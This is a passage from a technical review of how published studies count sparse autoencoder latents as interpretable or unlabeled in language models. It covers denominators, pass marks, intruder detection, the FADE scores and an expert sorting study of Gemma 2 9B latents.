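| Unlabeled share without these latents | 33% | 43% |
| Unlabeled share with these latents | 53% | 48% |

The larger autoencoder looks better than the smaller one when the rare latents are excluded, but worse when they are included. Detection scores show the same reversal, from 41 and 50 percent to 59 and 55 percent.

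The unlabeled share also depends on the corpus. On the Pile, only 15 percent of the larger autoencoder's latents were this rare. If a third of the others still fail, its unlabeled share, counting the rare latents as unlabeled, falls from 53 to 43 percent.

Neither way of counting rarely active latents is wrong, but each has a bias. A latent that is active five times in 10 million tokens may have a clear pattern, and a researcher who counts it as unlabeled treats a shortage of text as a fault in the latent. Leaving such latents out of the count favors autoencoders that have many of them.

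Stricter filters can remove most of a sample. Van der Ben and colleagues drew 2,000 latents from their Apertus autoencoder and looked for activity above a minimum strength in four corpora of only 320,000 tokens each. They found 264 active latents. Requiring ten activating excerpts cut that number by 51 percent, to 130. If labels failed for 39 of those 130, the unlabeled share would be 30 percent. Counting the excluded latents as unlabeled would raise it to 66 percent of the 264 active latents, or 95 percent of the original 2,000.

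Whether a paper counts dead latents can change its unlabeled share even more. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and called a latent dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of latents were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35 percent in the one with 4 million and 65 percent in the one with 34 million. If 20 percent of the live latents in each were unlabeled, counting the dead ones as unlabeled too would raise the shares to 22, 48 and 72 percent.

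### Seven published figures

Early researchers often relied on human judges. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied an autoencoder with 4,096 latents for a one-layer language model. It excluded 168 dead latents and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples, together 11 percent of the total.

One of the researchers then rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He interpreted each one and scored the interpretation separately at different levels of activation, out of a maximum of 14 points. The points reflected his confidence, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fit both the activating tokens and the tokens the latent promotes. The team considered scores above 8 "quite interpretable". The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

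More than half of the ratings pass, but each rating covers only one range of a latent's activation strength, so this isn't the percentage of latents that pass. Strong activations fit the interpretations better than weak ones, so a sample with more weak activations would probably have produced a lower percentage of passing ratings for the same latents.

The table compares this result with six others from earlier sections. The two from 2023 are of historical interest, since the models and methods have changed a great deal. The last column gives the percentage of latents that pass, and the rest are unlabeled.

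| Source | Model | Judge | What was counted | Test and pass mark | Percent that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 (history) | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | All 307,200 neurons | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | Over 0.3 |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 (history) | One-layer model | One human | Ranges of activation strength, with 11% of latents excluded | More than 8 of 14 points | Over 50 |
| Tian and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | A language model | 2,061 latents, after excluding 79% of the sample | At least 0.9 on SAEBench's test | 65 |
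| Parkhamchuk and Payne, undated | Gemma 2 2B | Two humans | The first 50 latents | Five criteria for a good label | 62 |
| Meng and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | Human check | 200 random latents | Accurate label for a coherent pattern | 12 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Measured activations | 300 latents not used in training | Sentences that fit the label activate the latent more than others do | 63 with default labels, 77 with GPT-5's |
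| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 250 latents | Three descriptions all pass | 80 |

The highest and lowest figures both depend heavily on the method. Almost none of the latents that Paulo and colleagues labeled would reach OpenAI's pass mark either. Liu and colleagues reached 80 percent after repeated revision, up from 8 percent on the first attempt.

The 62 and 65 percent figures for Gemma 2 2B come from tests with little in common, so their closeness does not show agreement. The 62 percent figure is also based on only 50 latents, which gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 48 to 75 percent. Human judges can disagree even about the same autoencoder, as Kim and colleagues' experts did.

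Other percentages in these papers are easy to mistake for the share of latents that are interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had Claude use labels to judge which tokens each latent or neuron promotes, and report average accuracies of 74 percent for latents and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing gives 50 percent. Templeton and colleagues found latents for about 60 percent of London's boroughs in their largest autoencoder. This is the share of those concepts that have a latent, so it does not show how many latents are interpretable.

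### What a fair comparison would take

Tian and colleagues reported that 65 percent of latents were interpretable in Gemma 2 2B, and Meng and colleagues reported 12 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Most of this gap could come from the denominator rather than from how easy the latents are to label. Tian and colleagues sampled roughly 9,800 latents and tested 2,061, of which 1,347 passed. That is 65 percent of the latents tested but only about 14 percent of those sampled. The true share could be higher than 14 percent, because many of the excluded latents may have good labels.

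The tests also differ. Tian and colleagues' threshold of 0.9 requires 13 correct answers out of 14, but most of the excerpts are random text. Meng and colleagues checked by hand whether the strongest exemplars shared a pattern and whether the label described it. A label that is somewhat too broad could pass the first test and fail the second. The two sets of labels probably also came from different explainers.

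To compare the two autoencoders properly, researchers would have to rerun nearly everything after training. They would need to:

- use the same corpus and the same rule for excluding rare latents
- draw the exemplars in the same way
- write all the labels with one explainer and one prompt
- score them with one test, one scorer and one pass mark

Even then, researchers couldn't attribute a remaining difference to the language models alone unless the autoencoders also matched in size, layer and sparsity. An easier first step would be to check 200 of the latents that Tian and colleagues originally sampled, using Meng and colleagues' checking method. If only about 12 percent had accurate labels, the two original percentages wouldn't be evidence that the models differ.

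### Comparisons within one pipeline

Percentages from the same pipeline and run are much easier to compare. Paulo and colleagues also labeled neurons in Gemma 2 9B, counting a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active on a token. At a pass mark of 0.70 on fuzzing, 75 percent of these neurons are unlabeled, compared with about 33 percent of latents in the larger autoencoder. The neurons' median score and both quartiles are lower than the latents', so the latents would still do better at a somewhat different pass mark.

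Even in a single run, which explainer leaves fewer latents unlabeled can depend on the score threshold. The score distributions for Llama 70B and Claude cross. By the earlier estimates, Claude leaves slightly fewer latents unlabeled at a threshold of 0.70 but more at 0.80. Researchers who report only one threshold can't rule out a reversal at another.

Evaluating autoencoders on the same corpus doesn't make every comparison fair. An autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B had a median fuzzing score of 0.81, higher than either Gemma autoencoder's. But Paulo and colleagues trained the Llama autoencoders on the web dataset they used for evaluation, while the Gemma autoencoders had different training data. The higher score could be partly due to a closer match between the training data and the test texts.

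Sparsity may also confound these comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders and, for each model and size, gave every design the same data in the same order. Many of their measures still varied with L0, the average number of latents active on a token, and they found that a lower L0 often helps human interpretability. If researchers train each design at only one L0, the design that looks more interpretable may just be sparser. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each new design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines.

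Even when two autoencoders are compared using the same pipeline, the result holds only for the scoring method used. Van der Ben and colleagues compared a Matryoshka autoencoder with a standard one on Pythia, keeping the pipeline fixed. The mean simulation scores differed by 0.44 standard deviations and the mean fuzzing scores by 0.01. If scores are normally distributed and 30 percent of latents fall below a simulation-score threshold in the higher-scoring design, about 47 percent do in the other. With a fuzzing threshold that 30 percent of latents miss in one design, the two shares would be nearly equal.

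Comparisons between explainers can be more precise because both explainers can label the same latents. Suppose 30 percent of 300 latents are unlabeled with one explainer and 25 percent with another. If each explainer had labeled a separate random sample of 300, the margin of error on the 5-point difference, at 95 percent confidence, would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.75}{300}} \approx 0.071$$

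so the difference could easily be chance. If both labeled the same 300 latents, only those that switch between passing and failing matter. If 7.5 percent of latents pass only with the second explainer and 2.5 percent pass only with the first, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.075 + 0.025 - 0.05^2}{300}} \approx 0.035$$

and the difference is fairly clear. The scorer should also use the same test excerpts for both labels, since a different draw alone can change a latent's score. The same method works for comparing prompts or exemplars. It doesn't work for two separately trained autoencoders, because their latents have no one-to-one match. Researchers then have to compare whole score distributions from larger random samples.

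### The Minimum Reporting Checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist to make results from different papers easier to compare. It has five items:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, such as ten from the top 100
- the number of independent random draws, with a note of the limitation if there was only one
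- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC or the lift for the top-ranked latents

The checklist covers the factors varied in the experiments but omits some that were kept fixed, including the scorer. Changing the scorer alone can change the percentage, as happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B scored the same labels. The checklist also omits the test's non-activating excerpts, the form of the labels, and whether the explainer could return no label.

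None of the five items from van der Ben and colleagues covers the pass mark, presumably because their paper compares scores rather than percentages. Two papers could match on all five items but use different pass marks, so that one reports 25 percent of the latents as unlabeled and the other reports 75 percent of the same latents.

The checklist also has no item for which latents the researchers excluded, since its sampling item covers only the excerpts for each latent. Researchers could fill this gap by reporting how many latents remain at each stage. In the Apertus example, those counts would be 2,000 sampled, 264 active, 130 with ten excerpts and 91 with a passing label. A reader could then calculate the unlabeled share using any of the first three counts as the denominator.

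## Telling a failed label from a latent with no describable pattern

A low score doesn't show whether the explainer missed a pattern or there was none to find. Puri and colleagues tell their explainer to return "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the sentences have no common theme, but a model that misses a pattern gives the same answer as one that correctly finds none. A tie between two labelers, like the one between Delphi and the agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built, doesn't distinguish these cases either.

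### Finding the odd text out

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose score latents without using labels. In their main method, intruder detection, a judge reads five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, and the judge has to pick out the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. The four genuine excerpts come from the same tenth of the activation range and have their active tokens marked, while the intruder has a similar number of marks in random places. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy over many such sets, and guessing would score 20 percent.

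If the judge can reliably find the intruder but the latent's label fails, the activating texts share something that the labeler didn't describe. If the judge does no better than guessing, the texts may have nothing in common, or the judge may have missed what they share.

The method can also recognize a latent with two triggers, such as the earlier one whose activating excerpts are split 60 to 40 between Socrates and Los Angeles. Suppose the judge looks for a text that resembles none of the others, and guesses if there are several. The four genuine excerpts all have the same topic 15.5 percent of the time and split two and two 34.6 percent of the time. In both cases, the intruder is the only text without a partner. They split three and one the other 49.9 percent of the time, which leaves two texts without a partner, so the judge is right half the time. The expected accuracy is

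$$0.155 + 0.346 + 0.5 \times 0.499 \approx 0.75$$

With twenty unrelated, equally common topics, the same judge would score only about 0.24. A latent with two triggers would therefore be easy to distinguish from one with dozens, even if a single-concept label failed for both.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Their average accuracy was 65 percent overall and 78 percent on the strongest activations. They scored over 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on only one in seven.

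Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The correlation between two people was similar, at 0.87 on 40 latents, although they saw only three to five sets per latent. The humans usually scored higher than the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker judge, averaged 27 percent, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that most of these latents had hardly any pattern.

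The table shows how the scores correlate with each other and with two tests that use labels.

| | Intruder, human | Intruder, Claude | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, human | | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Intruder, Claude | 0.84 | | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Latents whose texts clearly belong together tend to get labels that pass fuzzing, but the correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variance unexplained. The exceptions where people can find the intruder but the label scores badly are the useful cases for telling a failed label from a latent with no describable pattern.

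Example-embedding scoring, in the last row, is a cheaper method that replaces the judge with an embedding model of only 22 million parameters. It takes an activating excerpt $q_+$ and measures how much closer it is to $N$ other activating excerpts $e_i^+$ than to $N$ non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\cos(q_+, e_i^+) - \cos(q_+, e_i^-)\bigr]$$

If the average similarities are 0.40 and 0.25, $\Delta_+$ is 0.15. The method makes the reverse comparison for a non-activating excerpt, and the results over many sets give an AUC. This score agrees less well with human judgment, probably because the active tokens have little influence on the embedding, as in embedding scoring. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is missing.

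Anthropic used two related tests in 2024. In the first, Claude 3 Haiku read texts that activate each of two latents and predicted which latent a new text would activate. In the second, it read one latent's activating texts and predicted which of two nearly identical sentences would activate that latent. Anthropic's researchers developed the second test because of cases such as a "flower" latent that is active on one kind of flower but not another, which they took as a sign that either the latent or the interpretation was imprecise. Both tests use the activating texts instead of a written label, so a bad label can't cause a wrong prediction, but the model can still misread the texts.

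### When the judge misses the pattern

Jedryszek and Crook used intruder detection on Boltz-1, a model of biological molecules, in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, published in August 2026. Its latents are active on residues, the amino acids that make up a protein, rather than on words. They sampled 150 latents that were active fairly rarely from an autoencoder with 2,048, and kept 141 after removing those with too much or too little activity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 24 to 54 sets for each.

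At the pass mark, an accuracy of at least 0.5, only 17 of the 141 latents (12 percent) count as interpretable. Under a weaker criterion, accuracy significantly better than guessing, 61 (43 percent) do. For a latent with 42 sets, the median number, the pass mark requires 21 correct answers and the weaker criterion requires 14. Most of the 44 latents that meet only the weaker criterion have some pattern that the judge couldn't identify consistently, though a few met it by luck.

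An early pilot had given a much worse result, with nearly every latent scoring close to chance. Suspicious of this result, Jedryszek and Crook ran the test on 20 latents, each known to respond to a single amino acid. The judge's accuracy was 0.17, but it rose to 0.97 on the same latents when they raised the limit on the length of its answers from 16 tokens to 512. Without these controls, a formatting problem would have looked like a lack of patterns in nearly all the latents.

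Even with the longer limit, the judge mostly recognized amino acids and not their surroundings. A rule that compared only the marked residues had an accuracy of 0.363 across all sets, slightly better than the judge's 0.343, and it passed 16 of the same 17 latents. In 150 sets where the intruder had the same most common marked residue as the genuine excerpts, the judge's accuracy was 0.153. A latent that responds to an amino acid only in a particular structural setting could therefore fail the test despite having a clear pattern.

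One latent, for example, scored 0.42, below the pass mark, but its separately written label, about histidine and cysteine residues that bind zinc, was supported by annotations in a protein database. Annotated zinc-binding sites were about six times as common among the histidines and cysteines where the latent was active as among histidines and cysteines in general.

The researchers also tested the labels of the 17 latents that passed. Every label named the right amino acid or group of amino acids, but the claims about context held in only 11 of 16 testable cases. One label was about proline at structural boundaries, although the latent is active on 87 percent of all prolines and shows no preference for boundaries. This latent has a very simple pattern, and the explainer added a condition that isn't there. (Two of the other failed claims rest on too few residues to be sure.)

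In intruder detection, the placement of marks can also reveal the intruder. If the intruder's marks are in random places while the genuine excerpts are centered on their strongest activation, simply choosing an excerpt with an unmarked center finds the intruder 80 percent of the time. Jedryszek and Crook copied the intruder's marks from another of the latent's activating excerpts, which reduced this method's accuracy to chance. Paulo and Belrose placed the intruder's marks at random, so their scores could be too high if their genuine excerpts were centered.

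### Four scores for the same label

Puri and colleagues keep the label but examine how it fails. Their framework, FADE, adds two scores to the clarity and purity scores from the comparison of explainers.

Clarity tests a label on newly written text, while responsiveness uses real text. A model rates at least 500 sentences by whether the labeled concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. The score ignores the middle group and measures how well the latent's activation separates the other two. Both responsiveness and clarity rescale the AUC so that chance is 0:

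$$G = |2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1|$$

An AUC of 0.80 becomes a score of 0.60. Purity uses the same rated sentences as responsiveness.

Faithfulness measures the latent's effect on output. Let $R_0$ be the share of the model's continuations that express the concept when the latent is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any other tested strength. The score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

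If the share rises from 10 to 40 percent, the score is 0.33.

The four scores are most useful when they disagree. These are Puri and colleagues' own examples.

| What activates the unit | Problem with the label | Which scores are low |
|---|---|---|
| The expression "under someone's belt" | "Belt" is too imprecise | Clarity |
| "Each", along with many unrelated words | It covers only part of the activity | Clarity and purity |
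| One main concept and several others | It captures only the main one | Purity |
| A narrower pattern than the label describes | It is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

The "belt" case is clearly a labeling problem. Real sentences that mention a belt among the unit's activating texts often contain the expression, so responsiveness and purity are high. But someone who writes new sentences about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the unit.

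Many latents seem to have this problem. Puri and colleagues compared latents from a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder with neurons from the same layer. The latents had higher responsiveness (0.78 vs. 0.74) and purity (0.69 vs. 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 vs. 0.67). One cluster of latents scored low on clarity but moderate to high on the other two measures. Their labels were close to the right concept but too imprecise for text generated from them to activate the latents.

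A better label might not fix every latent in the cluster. One latent, with a label about "self" in object-oriented code, has a responsiveness of 0.93 and a purity of 0.81, but it is inactive on some uses of "self". The explainer may have missed a condition that distinguishes those uses, or the latent may have gaps that follow no rule, like the low-sensitivity latents that Tian and colleagues found. FADE gives the same low clarity in both cases.

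Low purity is just as ambiguous. Puri and colleagues accept that a latent may respond to unrelated topics, as long as its label covers all of them. For the latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, the label "mentions of Socrates" would have low purity, while "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would have high purity. A low score therefore shows that the label leaves out something that strongly activates the latent, but another short label might include it.

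The most direct evidence that the labeler is at fault comes from relabeling the same latents. Puri and colleagues' labels scored better than Neuronpedia's on clarity (0.57 compared with 0.43), responsiveness (0.78 compared with 0.67) and purity (0.69 compared with 0.60). Some of the gap may be due to their using FADE to tune their prompt. But because the latents were the same, the autoencoder can't explain all of the older labels' poor performance.

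Some of their own labels failed because preprocessing had removed line breaks from the corpus, which left latents that respond to line breaks with no real activating examples. The explainer received unrelated sentences and labeled one of these latents "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Someone who saw only those sentences would probably have concluded that the latent had no pattern, even though it has a very simple one.

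### Three experts and 16,384 latents

Kim and colleagues had people judge directly whether the problem lay in the labels or the latents. Three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience used a visual tool called DECODE to sort all 16,384 latents of a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder. For each latent, they saw 20 activating excerpts, five from each quarter of its activation range. They also saw labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), along with each label's detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

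Each expert worked through the latents in three stages.

1. They compared pairs of latents with similar decoder directions and set aside those that divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one latent was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a latent of its own.
2. They looked for a pattern in each remaining latent's excerpts and checked whether the labels described it.
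3. If the labels didn't, they decided whether the explainers had missed a surface pattern (such as a word fragment), missed a pattern in the context (such as a topic or tone), or had nothing coherent to find.

Each expert made 138 to 168 decisions in about two hours and placed 85 to 106 latents in a final category. Classifiers trained on those decisions sorted the rest. The table shows the totals, with the number each expert sorted by hand in parentheses.

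| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrarily split | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Surface pattern missed | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Context pattern missed | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |

Depending on the expert, 45 to 51 percent of the latents were well explained and 43 to 46 percent had no coherent pattern. The explainers missed a pattern in only 5 to 9 percent.

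These counts give an estimate of the labeler's part of the failures. It leaves out split latents, because their labels can be perfectly accurate. If $m$ latents have a pattern that the explainers missed and $n$ have no coherent pattern, the labeler's part is

$$L = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

For the first expert, $m$ is 70 + 731 = 801 and $n$ is 7,123, so $L$ is 10 percent. The same calculation with only the hand-sorted latents gives 5 of 21, or 24 percent.

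| Labeler's part of the failures | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Hand-sorted latents only | 24% | 31% | 19% |

Neither row is an unbiased estimate.

The hand-sorted latents aren't a random sample. Unusual and ambiguous latents are overrepresented because DECODE first recommends a typical case from each of 20 or 30 clusters, regardless of size, and then recommends cases that are difficult for its classifiers. There are also only 21 to 31 failures per expert, so the standard error would be 7 to 9 percentage points even in a random sample.

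The full set avoids that selection but depends on the classifiers, which were poor. Kim and colleagues checked them against a reference set of the 233 latents that at least one expert had put in a final category. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 judged these latents separately, and the researcher then made the final decision. The experts' decisions had a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' had 0.23 to 0.29. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The reference set is harder than average, so the classifiers may have done better on the remaining latents, but that has not been measured.

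The classifiers had little chance of distinguishing latents whose pattern the explainers missed from latents with no pattern. For each latent, they received 11 numbers summarizing its label scores, the agreement among explainers and its activations. None of these numbers directly measures whether a person can see a pattern in the excerpts, so if all three explainers miss a pattern, the latent can look just like one without a pattern. The classifiers also had very few examples of missed patterns. The first expert's three cases of a missed surface pattern became 70 in the full set, and the second expert's six became 1,187.

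### What "no coherent pattern" can hide

The experts judged each latent from 20 fixed excerpts and usually spent about a minute on it. One expert wanted to test a hypothesis by typing in new text, but the tool didn't allow it. The same expert found surface patterns easier to miss than patterns of meaning. If the expert and all three explainers missed the same word fragment, the latent would count as having no pattern.

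More time seems to reveal more patterns. The reference judgments took about two minutes per latent and recorded a missed pattern in 27 of the 233 latents (12 percent). The experts had chosen one of those two categories in 20 of their 279 final decisions (7 percent). In one case, an expert rejected the label "missing" because few excerpts seemed to match it. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label.

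Output-side latents and latents with two or three unrelated triggers may also have ended up in this category because the scheme had no better one for them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds may need their own category.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share $q$ of the latents in the "no coherent pattern" category could get a good label from a better labeler, the labeler's part becomes

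$$L' = L + (1 - L)\,q$$

If $q$ were 20 percent, the full-set estimates of 10 to 16 percent would rise to between 28 and 33 percent. Nobody has measured $q$ for this autoencoder, so the 20 percent is only an illustration.

The experts looked for patterns missing from the combined labels of three explainers. An ordinary pipeline with a single explainer would presumably miss more patterns, so the labeler would account for more of the failures there than it did in this study.

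People could also err in the other direction, by seeing a pattern in 20 excerpts that wouldn't hold in new text and then blaming the explainers for missing it. The experts also differed in how strict they were, mainly over whether a latent was well explained or had no coherent pattern. But all three attributed several times as many failures to the latents as to the explainers, both in the full set and, by a smaller margin, among the latents they sorted by hand.

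Automatic scores would have missed many of those failures. Kim and colleagues also sorted the latents using score thresholds alone. In the reference set, this method put 58 percent of the latents without a coherent pattern in the "well explained" category and correctly identified only 10 percent of them. The threshold was lenient, an average score of 0.35 on tests where guessing scores 0.5. A stricter threshold would have caught more of these latents but also rejected more good labels.

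Intruder detection would be a natural next test for the roughly 7,000 latents in each expert's "no coherent pattern" category, because it doesn't need a label and Delphi already includes it. Latents that passed would probably have either a pattern that both the explainers and the expert missed, or a few triggers that no single concept covers. Output-side latents could still fail, because the judge is given only the text that activates them.
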